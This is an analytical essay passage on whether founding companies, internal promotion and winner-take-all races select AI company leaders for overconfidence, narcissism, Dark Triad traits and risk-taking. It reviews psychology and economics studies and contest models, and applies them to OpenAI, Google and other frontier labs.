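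Founders face poor odds. According to figures from Åstebro and colleagues, cited by Kerr and colleagues, more than half of start-ups have stopped operating after six years, and three quarters of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. Founders who know this could be overconfident if they think they will beat the odds, but not if they accept the odds because the prize is so large.

Camerer and Lovallo's market-entry experiment was a way to separate the two explanations. In a simplified version with invented payoffs, twelve players decide privately whether to enter a market with room for four. Anyone who stays out neither gains nor loses money. The experimenter ranks the entrants, pays the top four $10 each and takes $10 from each of the others. If eight people enter, the gains and losses cancel out, but if eleven enter, they lose $30 in total.

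A lottery determines the ranking in some rounds, and a quiz determines it in others. The stakes are identical, so people who like to gamble should enter about as often in both. If eight people enter when the ranking is random but eleven enter when it depends on the quiz, liking to gamble can't explain the extra three. Some entrants must wrongly think they are better at quizzes than the others.

People tend to overestimate their chances in market-entry experiments, especially when the players have selected themselves. If the experimenter advertises for people who are good at quizzes, each volunteer may be right that she is better than most people, but she is playing against other volunteers who are good at quizzes too. An AI founder could make the same mistake without being vain. He may be more careful and capable than most people in technology, but forget that his rivals also had to be exceptional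 to enter the race.

The most overconfident founders may then do worse once they have to compete. Hmieleski and Baron found that in industries that change unpredictably, founders' high confidence in their abilities went with better firm performance if they were moderately optimistic about life in general, but with worse performance if they were very optimistic. In stable industries, high confidence made little difference. AI is an unpredictable industry, so if the result applies there, overconfidence would help people start AGI companies and then make them more likely to lose to competitors.

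### Narcissism and the Dark Triad

In personality research, narcissism is a trait people have to varying degrees, marked by grandiosity, entitlement and a need for admiration. Narcissism, Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and low empathy) make up the Dark Triad.

More narcissistic people are more likely to want to start a business. Leung and colleagues studied about 5,000 people in six samples from France, Japan and the Netherlands, including students, employees and business owners. People who scored higher on narcissism agreed more strongly with statements such as "I am ready to do anything to be an entrepreneur", as Dolan reported in *Narcissism is associated with entrepreneurial intention but not business success* (2021). Among business owners, narcissism was unrelated to how many people they employed or how much growth they expected, but the narcissistic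 owners said their firms were outperforming their main competitors. Their firms may have been doing better in ways that headcount doesn't measure, such as profit, but the simpler explanation is that the owners overrated themselves.

The kind of narcissism also matters. A study of 385 business students by Baldegger and colleagues, reviewed in *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), distinguished the desire for admiration from rivalry. Students who wanted admiration were more inclined to start a business, while more rivalrous students were less inclined. Rivalry would be the more worrying trait in the leader of an AI company racing to build AGI, because someone who mainly wants admiration could get it by cooperating publicly with other companies.

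Brownell's *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?* describes research linking all three Dark Triad traits to becoming an entrepreneur. She suggests that some founders may want control over other people as well as over their own work. Machiavellianism is probably the closest to power-seeking of the traits in this literature, because at high levels it includes manipulating others and seeking control over them. Its link to starting a business is some of the most direct evidence for the argument's first step. But Brownell reports that only narcissism was associated with better venture performance, which suggests that Machiavellian people are more likely to start companies but no more likely to succeed at it.

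Her later paper, *The Triad Divided* (2024), complicates this by modelling the relationship between founders' traits and performance as a curve. In USC Marshall's *Study Finds Power Shifts at Work Can Boost Employee Energy and Productivity*, she explains that founders with moderate levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy encouraged their teams to share knowledge, partly by discouraging conflict, and that the damage appeared only at extreme levels. A straight-line correlation could miss this pattern. If the pattern holds for AI companies, competition would favour somewhat manipulative founders over those who are either guileless or ruthless.

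Brownell's results on narcissism and success conflict with Leung's, and other studies don't resolve the conflict. *The mediating role of entrepreneurial social identity* (2025) found that narcissism had a positive effect on entrepreneurial success in a survey of Hungarian students, whose businesses must be fairly new. Burger, Kanbach and Kraus (2023), in *The role of narcissism in entrepreneurial activity*, reviewed 75 articles and concluded that narcissism may help at first and mostly does harm later. That could reconcile some of the results. A grand vision probably helps a founder raise the first money and recruit the first staff, whereas ignoring advice does more harm once there is a large organisation to run.

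Narcissism can harm a company by driving co-founders away. *The dynamics of narcissism in founding teams* (Lang, Berg and colleagues, 2025) followed 911 American technology companies founded in 2010 for up to ten years, estimating each founder's narcissism from LinkedIn data. Teams with a higher average level were more likely to lose co-founders, and those departures reduced growth. The effect was weaker when narcissism varied more within the team, perhaps because one person who wants attention can work with others who don't. Several of OpenAI's co-founders also left, but we can't infer anything about their personalities from that alone, since people also leave over strategy, money or a better idea.

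### Starting and succeeding

If a trait affects only who starts companies, the founders who win will have as much of it as those who lose, so competition between them will not have selected for it.

The table compares the evidence on starting a business with the evidence on succeeding at it. The correlations with success come from Rauch and Frese's meta-analysis, as Kerr and colleagues report them.

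| Trait | Link with starting a business | Link with success |
|---|---|---|
| Need for achievement | Founders score higher than managers | r = .30 |
| Belief in one's own ability | More confident people are likelier to start | r = .25 |
| Internal locus of control | Predicts starting in most studies | r = .13 |
| Risk-taking | Predicts intending to start, and starting | r = .10 |
| Openness to experience | Founders score higher than managers | Positive for performance overall, negative for survival past eight years in one study |
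| Narcissism | Predicts intending to start | Mixed |

Ambition and confidence both distinguish founders from other people and predict their success, but risk-taking predicts success only weakly. With a correlation of .10, if we split founders into a bolder half and a more cautious half, about 53% of the bolder founders would have above-average success, compared with 47% of the cautious ones. The same calculation for need for achievement gives 60% and 40%.

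Another meta-analysis, by Zhao and colleagues, combined 60 studies and found that willingness to take risks was the trait most strongly linked to wanting to start a business, but had no correlation with how the business later performed. Kessler and colleagues interviewed 227 Austrian founders three times between 1998 and 2005 and found that risk-taking predicted whether a firm made its first sales, but not whether it survived. In another Austrian study, the 153 new business owners who met the researchers' criteria for success were only moderately inclined to take risks.

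These results mostly concern average performance and survival. Bold founders could do no better than others on average and still be over-represented among both the bankruptcies and the largest fortunes. A race in which one company takes most of the prize might reward such founders, but we can't determine whether it does from correlations among small businesses.

Staying in business may select for other traits. In the German household survey, more agreeable people were more likely to give up self-employment. This is slight evidence that competition leaves less accommodating people in charge, although many people give up self-employment to take a better job.

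For technology start-ups, the mix of people seems to matter as well. In *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (2023), McCarthy and colleagues used machine learning to infer 30 facets of the Big Five from founders' Twitter activity, and tested how these related to the success of companies listed in Crunchbase. According to a summary on Online Gravity, teams whose members had complementary personalities did significantly better, and up to 8% of people worldwide may have the potential to be successful founders. That would be more than 600 million people, too many for a founder's personality to distinguish the dozen or so who lead AI companies.

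Personality also leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. According to *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics*, the Big Five account for about 10–15% of the differences in entrepreneurial performance. Other factors include timing, industry, money, skill and luck.

### What carries over to AI founders

Very little of this research concerns people like Altman, Amodei or Musk. The studies include firms and founders that didn't need to raise billions of dollars, such as North American makers of architectural woodwork, the heads of private schools and 89 members of an Italian association of tourism start-ups.

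Many of the people studied hadn't founded anything. Of the 23 empirical studies of narcissism that Liu and colleagues reviewed, at least eight relied wholly or partly on students, and most students who say they will start a company probably won't. Burger and colleagues complain that researchers have used the word "entrepreneur" for anyone from a student with a vague ambition to a hired manager.

About 87% of the studies in Liu's review relied on self-reports. This is a particular problem for measuring confidence and narcissism, because people who overrate themselves may also overrate their businesses. About 65% of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether confident people start companies or whether running a company makes people confident. An AI founder whose company was just valued at billions of dollars could easily have become more confident since starting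 it.

Of these findings, founders' strong need for achievement is the most likely to apply to AI founders. The gap with managers on this trait is largest among people who founded their firms, and trying to build AGI is extremely ambitious. High confidence probably applies for the same reason. The evidence on risk is weaker. It suggests that AI founders may be less afraid than most people of losing their own money and reputations, but it gives no reason to think they care less about strangers' lives. The argument depends most on power-seeking, which these studies hardly measure except through Machiavellianism.

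The averages could understate how unusual AI founders are. If founders score half a standard deviation higher on a trait than other people on average, and both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a score that one non-founder in a thousand reaches is about five times as common among founders. AI founders might come from this extreme group, because only an extraordinarily driven person would try to compete with Google. Or they might be more typical founders who happened to know the right researchers in 2015.

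These differences also apply to founders of ordinary companies. They support the claim that people who start companies are unusual, but not the claim that AGI attracts more extreme founders than rockets or social networks do. Testing the second claim would mean comparing AI founders with other technology founders, and a sample of a dozen people is too small to show anything but a very large difference.

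These averages are also easy to apply too confidently to particular people. Macquarie University's *Why some of the most successful startup founders are ‘a bit toxic’* (2026) uses Musk and Altman to illustrate the claim that driven founders often display Dark Triad traits. But the research it describes is about how leaders' behaviour affects their employees' innovation, and the article includes no measurements of either man's personality. Even if a trait correlates at about .25 with starting a business, a randomly chosen founder would score lower on it than a randomly chosen non-founder more than a third of the time.

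## Does wanting power help people reach the top of a company?

The second step of the selection argument is that wanting power helps people rise within a company. Most heads of large companies, including Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, rose through the companies they run. Power-seekers might compete for senior posts more often than other people, the people making the appointments might prefer them, or power-seekers might be better at the work.

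Power-seekers can win a much larger share of promotions just by competing for them more often, even when nobody prefers them. Suppose one employee in ten badly wants power and always applies for promotion, while only a third of the others apply. If a committee chose among the applicants at random, power-seekers would get 25% of the promotions. With the same application rates and random choice at the next level up, they would get half.

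The evidence that people differ in this way is mostly indirect. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* gives reasons to expect agreeable employees to stay where they are. They tend not to be very competitive or demanding, and some may give up a promotion to please others. But they also get along with people, which could make employers more likely to promote them.

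### The need for power

The psychologist David McClelland didn't trust people to report their own motives, so he showed them ambiguous pictures and asked them to write a story about each. Trained coders looked for characters who were trying to influence, impress or control someone, and people who kept writing about such characters scored high on the need for power. The coders also scored restraint, which McClelland called activity inhibition, by counting how often the word "not" appeared. Someone who writes that a character wanted to shout but did not, for example, is at least thinking about holding back.

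In a study published in 1982, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis compared these scores with how far managers at the telephone company AT&T had risen after 8 and 16 years. The managers had written their stories early in their careers. Among non-technical managers, those who rose furthest tended to have a fairly strong need for power, high restraint, and a weak need for affiliation (the desire to be on friendly terms with people).

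McClelland thought restraint mattered because people with a strong need for power and little restraint used their power impulsively and for themselves, while those with more restraint used it to get an organisation to do things. *Managers motivation profiles* explains that he also thought managers who needed to stay on good terms with their subordinates made worse decisions. Later researchers have found more value in this need for affiliation than he did.

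Because the stories came years before the promotions, this is good evidence that the need for power helps people rise and isn't just a result of having risen. It could have helped by leading these managers to seek promotion more often, impress their bosses or do better work, and the evidence doesn't show which. The pattern didn't predict promotion among AT&T's technical managers, who were responsible for engineering, and people who rise inside an AI laboratory may have more in common with that group.

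The power motivation McClelland measured is also milder than it sounds. He and David Burnham define it as a desire "to have impact, to be strong and influential", and say it doesn't refer to dictatorial behaviour (quoted in Batista, 2006, *McClelland and Burnham on Power and Management*). A scientist who wants to cure cancer and be famous for it might score high. A responsible executive and a patient schemer could both score high on power and restraint, and we couldn't tell them apart by counting how often they write "not".

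*Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites studies in which people with a strong power motive took more risks when gambling, made more autocratic business decisions and shared less money. If the same is true of executives, a company that promotes people who want power will also get somewhat more risk-taking, even if nobody intended it.

### Narcissism

The clearest evidence that others prefer a certain kind of person comes from research on narcissism. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) separated being chosen or seen as a leader, called leader emergence, from leading well. Narcissism had a correlation of .16 with leader emergence (18 samples, 3,131 people), after adjustment for imprecise measurement. Its correlation with leading well was .03 (32 samples), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

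Most of the emergence studies used undergraduates. Researchers typically gave a group a task without appointing a leader, then had people rate who had led. Narcissists do well in such groups because they tend to be well dressed, funny and self-assured, and strangers take this for competence. The impression seems to wear off. The correlation was .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer, although the margins of error overlap. In one study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, discussion groups met for several weeks. Members at first called the narcissists among them confident and entertaining, but by the end called them hostile and arrogant.

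A correlation of .16 is small, but small differences matter more when very few people get the top job. If companies each chose the one person in a thousand who seemed most like a leader, about 23% of those chosen would be in the top tenth for narcissism. With the correlation of .09 for people who had known each other longer, the figure would be 16%. Both calculations assume that the pattern among students in discussion groups also holds at the extremes, which nobody has shown.

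Extraversion explains the whole effect of narcissism on emerging as a leader. Narcissism correlates at .55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates at .33 with emerging as a leader. If narcissists emerged only because they are outgoing and assertive, the correlation between narcissism and emergence should be about .55 × .33, or .18. The actual figure is slightly lower. When Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, the effect of narcissism fell to −.03, which means that narcissists were no more likely to emerge as leaders than other people who were equally extraverted.

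That is less reassuring than it seems, because boards that want energetic, assertive chief executives will still end up with more narcissists than if they chose at random, even if they aren't looking for narcissism. Psychologists also count assertiveness as part of extraversion, and it may overlap with wanting to be in charge. Holding extraversion constant could therefore remove some of the trait the selection argument is about.

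There is slight evidence that selection for narcissism isn't strong among ordinary managers. In these studies, leaders' narcissism scores varied almost as much as other people's, whereas they should vary much less if companies rarely promoted modest people.

Narcissists don't seem to get ahead by being better at the work. More narcissistic people rated their own leadership higher (a correlation of .29), but narcissism was barely related to the ratings they got from supervisors (.04) and peers (.02). In six samples with 1,713 working adults, supervisors gave the best ratings to leaders with moderate narcissism, though the effect was small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that people higher in the other two Dark Triad traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, did their jobs less well.

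### Psychopathy

Writers on business often claim that psychopaths do well in companies. A recent study of managers, *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX*, repeats in its background section that people with psychopathic traits can sometimes rise quickly through the ranks. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) tested the idea in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords*, a meta-analysis of 92 samples. They found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones, but both relationships were weak.

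If the correlation with becoming a leader were .10, the usual benchmark for a small effect, 14% of leaders would score as high as the top tenth of non-leaders in a group with equal numbers of each. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

The results differed for men and women. In their summary for other psychologists, Landay and Harms write that women are penalized for behaving in stereotypically male ways, while companies fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies at all. Nearly all the people in charge of frontier AI companies are men, so the more worrying finding applies to them. But for the selection argument to hold, the process would have to favour dangerous people, not just fail to screen them out.

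### Disagreeable people

Many studies measure leaders' personalities after they have become leaders, so they can't show whether leaders were unpleasant before they gained power or became so afterwards. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities* by tracing people who had taken personality tests as students at American universities, on average 14 years earlier. To measure these people's current power at work, they asked about their influence over decisions, their ability to reward and punish subordinates, and their rank.

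Among 457 people, those who had been more extraverted as students had more power, with a standardised effect of .25 (on roughly the same scale as a correlation). The effect of disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, was .05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anderson and colleagues repeated the study with 214 other people and also had 540 coworkers rate them. The effects were .24 for extraversion and .02 for disagreeableness. Being disagreeable didn't help men or women, in large or small organisations, or even in workplaces that people described as harsh and selfish. Moderately disagreeable people had no advantage either.

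The coworkers' ratings of how the 214 people behaved at work suggest a reason. Anderson and colleagues compared this behaviour with each person's power and earlier disagreeableness.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant and aggressive, such as intimidating others | .21 | .22 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | .36 | −.23 |
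| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | .49 | −.09 (not significant) |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | .45 | −.11 (not significant) |

Disagreeable people were more intimidating, which was associated with having more power, but less caring and generous, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimate that intimidation raised their power by .11 on the same scale and that the lack of generosity lowered it by .16, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

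This explanation is less certain than the main result. The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, and having power may make it easier to intimidate people and to make influential friends. The participants also chose which coworkers to nominate, and probably left out their enemies.

The main result is also compatible with a small advantage for disagreeable people. In the larger sample, the margin of error for disagreeableness runs from −.04 to .14, the top of which is close to the correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader. So the study doesn't really conflict with the work on narcissism and psychopathy, and all of it is compatible with nasty people having a slight edge or none. Anderson and colleagues also point out that disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as agreeable people, so organisations weren't keeping them out.

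More importantly for the selection argument, being disagreeable isn't the same as wanting power. The behaviour most closely associated with power was building alliances, and disagreeable people did no more of it than anyone else. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that strong alliances are generally important to power in all areas of life. Someone who wanted control and pursued it patiently through charm would appear in these data as an extravert with many friends. Anderson's results count heavily against the idea that bullies win, but they provide little evidence about whether ambitious, likeable people do.

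### Contests and lotteries

Influential families had so much control over appointments at the University of Basel that the city changed the rules. From 1718, the university drew up a shortlist of qualified candidates for each professorship, often three, and picked one by lot. In *How to prevent leadership hubris*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested the same idea on 864 students in Zurich.

The students worked in groups of six and took a general-knowledge quiz. In 48 groups the highest scorer became the leader. In another 48 the researchers picked the leader at random, and in the remaining 48 they picked one of the top three scorers at random. The leader then decided how to divide some money. The fairest option gave everyone 210 units, and the default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. Two selfish options gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, or the leader 370 and the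 others 10 each. A leader who chose the most selfish option over the fairest gained 160 units, while the other five lost 1,000 in total.

Berger and colleagues define hubris as abuse of power by overconfident people, so they looked at leaders who had overestimated their own quiz scores. Among these leaders, 11 of the 28 who had won the contest chose a selfish option, compared with 3 of the 25 selected by a mixture of contest and lottery and 6 of the 17 selected by pure lottery. When the researchers described the contest to 56 other people, only 4 thought a selfish split was appropriate, so the contest winners weren't simply taking what others thought they had earned.

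The lottery looks much less useful once the other leaders are included. The regression results imply that 15 of the 48 contest winners chose a selfish option, nearly the same as the 13 in the mixture and 14 in the pure lottery. Among leaders who had not overestimated their scores, the figures were 4 of 20 after the contest and 10 of 23 after the mixture. So adding a lottery seems to have changed which leaders were selfish more than how many were. Berger and colleagues report that the less confident leaders showed the opposite pattern, but have no explanation for it.

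Another problem is that the students estimated their scores after finding out whether they had become leader, and winning a quiz is a good reason to think you did well in it. The contest produced 28 overconfident leaders and the pure lottery 17, but some of the 28 may have become overconfident because they won. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether contests bring out hubris and could not test whether contests pick overconfident people. Chance decided which students faced which method, so any effect is closer to situational pressure than to selection.

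Every student in the experiment was a candidate, but in a real company people have to put themselves forward. A lottery among volunteers would still favour those who volunteer most often.

### Founders who appoint themselves

Almost all of this research is about people whom someone else put in charge, so it applies fairly directly to Pichai, Nadella and DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. It is harder to apply to Elon Musk, who didn't need anyone's approval to run xAI. Anderson and colleagues' larger sample excluded people who were self-employed or worked in organisations with fewer than five employees, and new companies usually start that small.

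An employee who alienates colleagues may miss a promotion, but a founder can keep the job even as colleagues leave. Founders could therefore avoid, at least at first, the penalty that cancelled out the gains from intimidation. Losing colleagues might still hurt them later, because good AI researchers can easily find work with a competitor, and narcissistic founding teams lose more co-founders.

Founders still have to win over investors and early staff, often in only a few meetings, which is when narcissists make their best impression. Promotion committees have usually watched their candidates for years. If narcissists do become less appealing as people get to know them, investors and early staff may be worse at screening them out than promotion committees are.

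The motive that suits the job may also change as a company grows. According to Batista, McClelland thought a strong need for achievement, which founders tend to have, was important for managing a small organisation. McClelland (2003) argues in *Power is the great motivator* that this need can get in the way in a large one, because people who are driven to achieve want to do things themselves. A scientist who founds a laboratory to solve a hard problem might therefore be glad to let someone else run it once it has thousands of staff, and the person most eager to take over might be the one who wants power.

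OpenAI was closer to the leaderless discussion groups than to promotion at AT&T, though it doesn't match either exactly. It had several ambitious founders and no obvious boss, so they had to decide among themselves who should lead, and Sam Altman took charge only in 2019. But the founders had known one another for much longer than the members of the discussion groups had.

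## Does a winner-take-all race favour leaders who take larger risks?

A founder's willingness to take risks barely predicts success in ordinary businesses, but in the race to AGI, the company that does best might get almost all of the reward. If so, a founder who usually fails but occasionally does extremely well could have a better chance of winning than one who is reliably good.

Suppose 100 people found AI companies. Eighty are cautious, and each has a 0.5% chance of a breakthrough large enough to win. Twenty are bold, and each has a 5% chance. On average, the cautious founders produce 0.4 breakthroughs in total and the bold founders produce 1.0. The bold founders therefore account for 71% of the expected breakthroughs, even though they are only 20% of the entrants and 19 out of 20 of them fail.

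These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If half of the bold successes later collapse, because of an accident or because a government punishes the company, the bold founders' share falls to 56% (0.5 of 0.9). If bold and cautious founders have equal odds of a breakthrough, the share stays at 20% and the contest doesn't select for boldness. So the argument needs a reason to think that bold founders have better odds of an enormous success.

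### Why a single prize rewards variance

Boldness can make an enormous success more likely without improving the average result. Suppose cautious and bold founders do equally well on average and both groups' results are normally distributed, but the bold founders' results are 1.5 times as spread out. The table measures results in standard deviations of the cautious group.

| Result needed to win | Cautious founders who reach it | Bold founders who reach it | Bold founders' advantage |
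|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1 above average | 16% | 25% | 1.6 times |
| 2 above average | 2.3% | 9.1% | 4 times |
| 3 above average | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 times |

Bold founders have more very good results and more very bad ones, but in a contest with one prize, going bankrupt is no worse than losing narrowly. Even if bold founders were worse at the job by half a standard deviation on average, they would still be about seven times as likely as cautious founders to reach the highest threshold.

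This also explains how selection could be strong among AI companies even though the correlation is weak among small businesses. A restaurant only has to earn enough to pay its rent, which puts it near the top of the table, where boldness hardly matters.

### When risk-takers take over

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, used a model of evolution and found that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, only sometimes cause risk-takers to survive and cautious people to die out. Economists had long conjectured that such contests have this effect.

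The main model randomly divides a very large population into groups of equal size. Each person inherits a preference for one gamble over the others, and the person whose gamble has the highest result in each group wins. Only the winner has children, who share the winner's preference and replace the whole group. The process then repeats with new groups.

In one of their examples, a safe choice always yields 1, while a risky choice yields 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. When people compete in pairs, a risk-taker beats a cautious opponent only one time in three, so cautious people eventually take over. But a risk-taker competing against four cautious people also wins a third of the time, which is more than an equal share of one fifth. With these payoffs, risk-takers win more than their share in any group of five or more, whatever the mix, so they eventually take over.

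Small groups can favour risk too. A different gamble pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1, and it beats the safe choice in pairs. Success in a small group depends on how often a gamble beats the alternatives. In a large group, the winner will almost certainly have an exceptional result, so the choice most likely to produce the very highest results spreads. A frontier AI race with about a dozen serious competitors is large enough for the first gamble to succeed, but other gambles might need many more competitors.

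Dekel and Scotchmer also modelled a single contest among the whole population. This is closer to the AI race, where the companies all compete with one another. They expected risk-takers to do at least as well there, but their result was weaker. They could prove that a gamble takes over only if it can reach results that the alternative never could. If cautious people can also reach the top result, then in a large enough contest several people of both kinds will probably reach it, and the winner among them is a matter of luck. For AGI, it therefore matters whether a cautious company would be unable to build it or just less likely to build it first.

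The assumption that children inherit the winner's preference is harder to apply to companies. The closest equivalent is imitation, since new founders may copy whoever won the last contest and investors may look for someone similar to fund. That could have happened after ChatGPT. But if the first company to build AGI ends the race, there won't be a next generation of competitors, so the only selection that matters is who wins that race.

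### People who gamble because they are behind

In a sailing race, a boat that follows the leader's course will usually finish behind the leader. A skipper in second place may try a different course, even one that is slower on average, hoping the wind will shift in her favour. If she were in front, she would keep to her course. Someone who saw only the second-placed boat might wrongly conclude that its skipper loved risk.

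Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, modelled contests in which people choose how much risk to take. The contestants have no taste for risk and only try to win. Each is either able or less able, and knows her own ability but not her rivals'. An able contestant who plays safe gets a good result, and a less able one gets a mediocre result. Any contestant who gambles gets either the best possible result or the worst. In one example, an able contestant who gambles gets the best result 25% of the time, and a less able one 20% of the time.

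When two people compete and half of the potential contestants are able, a less able person does better by playing safe. She wins half the time if her opponent is also less able, which gives her a 25% chance overall, compared with 20% if she gambles. With a third contestant, she does better by gambling. Playing safe can win only if both opponents are less able, and then only a third of the time, so her chance falls to about 8%, while gambling still gives her 20%.

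| Contestants | Share of potential contestants who are able | Who gambles | Chance that an able person wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Nobody | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | Less able people | 74.4% |
| 3 | 50% | Less able people | 66.5% |
| Unlimited | 50% | Everybody | 55.6% |

The working paper gives 48.5% for three contestants, but its assumptions imply 66.5%. A larger or more talented field makes an able winner less likely here, because it leads people to gamble and the result then depends more on luck. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) makes a similar point about contests with very large rewards and long odds, which increase the incentive to take risks, particularly for weaker competitors.

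This partly undermines the selection argument, because the people in the model are the same in every row. Their situation pushes them to gamble when the contest gets harder. If the race to AGI works like this, a bold strategy may be a sign that a company was behind, and only weak evidence of its leader's temperament.

Temperament can still affect who wins. *Contests as selection mechanisms* (March and Sahm, 2018) studies two-player contests in which each person's chance of winning depends on her effort relative to her opponent's. Greater risk aversion lowers a person's chance of winning unless she already has a large enough advantage. If the prize is large enough, a less able person can have the same chance of winning as a more able but more cautious opponent, or even a better one. The paper's laboratory experiment supported these predictions. The prize for building AGI could be extremely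 large, so this is the formal result that most supports the argument. But the exception for people with a large advantage could apply to Google, which had far more money than its challengers.

### Promotion by results

Contests inside a company may also favour people who take larger risks. The managers competing to become chief executive each run part of the business, and the board can see their results more easily than the risks they took. An overconfident manager underestimates risks and so takes more of them, which makes her more likely than a realistic colleague to have the best results, but also the worst.

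Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, showed in a formal model that a board trying to maximise the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. A risk-averse chief executive turns down some gambles that would be good for shareholders, and moderate overconfidence can correct for this. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and the model predicts that boards will fire chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid.

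This model favours somewhat overconfident people over both realists and fantasists. It also separates overconfidence from risk tolerance, since the two affect the company's value differently. Overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information, presumably because they think they already know the answer. A chief executive who merely tolerates risk has no such reason to avoid learning how large the risk is.

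Research on actual appointments gives the model some support. *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on chief executives' careers, concludes that selection doesn't stop biased managers from being promoted and that competition often helps them advance. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that overconfident executives were more likely to become CEO at companies with busy and entrenched boards. Such boards may mistake the lucky results of risk-taking for skill, whereas in Goel and Thakor's explanation the board knows what it is doing.

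Boards don't always prefer overconfident people. *Who shall succeed?* classified managers as overconfident, rational or diffident, and found that boards replacing a chief executive who had retired tended to choose someone of the same type. Boards tended to choose a rational successor when they had fired the chief executive, whatever that person's type, or when the company was doing badly. If AI companies behave in the same way, an overconfident leader who does well may be followed by another, while a serious failure would make a rational successor more likely.

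### What extreme success reveals

Boards and investors are more likely to reward mere risk-taking when the greatest successes are an unreliable sign of skill. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that extreme success can be a worse sign of skill than moderate success. Luck and self-reinforcing growth both weaken the connection between ability and results. A company that happens to release a popular product early attracts users, money and staff, which all help it make the next product, so its results can end up far better than its leader's ability would explain.

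A hypothetical group of 100 founders shows how the ranking can reverse. Ninety are able and steady, and 10 are reckless and less able. Each steady founder has a 60% chance of building a solid company and a 1% chance of building one that dominates its industry. For each reckless founder, both chances are 10%. On average, 54 of the 55 solid companies would have able founders, but only 0.9 of the 1.9 dominant companies would, or 47%. An investor who wanted to back an able founder would do better to choose a founder with a solid company than one with a dominant company.

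More rounds of competition don't necessarily select more skilled leaders. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of the survivors of a selection process can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to how much risk people take. So surviving several rounds of the AI race doesn't prove that a leader is exceptionally able, nor that the leader is reckless, because luck produces the effect in this model even when nobody is reckless.

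These results make it harder to learn anything about a leader from their success. ChatGPT's success could be evidence that Sam Altman has unusually good judgement or that he took an unusually large gamble.

### The attitudes of chief executives

Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, gave personality tests to senior executives and found that chief executives were much more risk-tolerant than members of the public of similar age. Companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions. Fast-growing companies, which most resemble AI companies, were more likely to have risk-tolerant leaders.

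Graham and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether risk-tolerant leaders make companies grow, whether growing companies hire such leaders, or whether running such a company changes people. They also warn that executives may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted.

They found that risk-averse chief executives got more of their pay as salary and less as bonuses, shares and options, which suggests that companies could select for risk tolerance without meaning to. Cautious people value uncertain pay less, so a company that pays mostly in shares has to offer them more to take the job, and would tend to attract bolder people instead. Start-ups commonly pay this way, whether or not they are building AGI.

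Chief financial officers are a better comparison group than the public for finding what distinguishes chief executives from others who might have got the job, because they are similarly senior. Graham and colleagues emphasise that chief executives differ from chief financial officers in optimism. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports in its press release on the research, *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk*, that 80% of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers. Finance may attract less optimistic people, but the gap is consistent with Goel and Thakor's prediction that the top job goes to people who expect things to turn out well.

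Cambridge Judge Business School describes research that distinguishes chief executives with a positive but realistic view of their own competence from those with an inflated one. The realistic group paid attention to their competitors and took calculated risks, while the others pursued grandiose strategies. A race could select for either kind of confidence, and investors might not be able to tell them apart.

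### The record of the AI companies

OpenAI is the best example for the argument. It spent heavily on training larger language models before anyone knew how capable they would become, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had built a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but had kept it from the public. OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users and became the best-known company in the field, and Google had to respond to a much smaller competitor.

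This also fits the explanation that companies gamble because they are behind. OpenAI could not outspend Google, but Google had more to lose because it had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect. A chatbot that made things up could do it a lot of harm and relatively little good. If Altman had run Google and Sundar Pichai had run OpenAI, each might have done roughly what the other did.

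Google lost its lead for a time by holding back, but then recovered. Once OpenAI had shown that people wanted chatbots, Google could release its own, and it had the researchers, computing capacity and money to catch up. This is close to March and Sahm's exception, in which caution needn't hurt somebody who starts with a large enough advantage.

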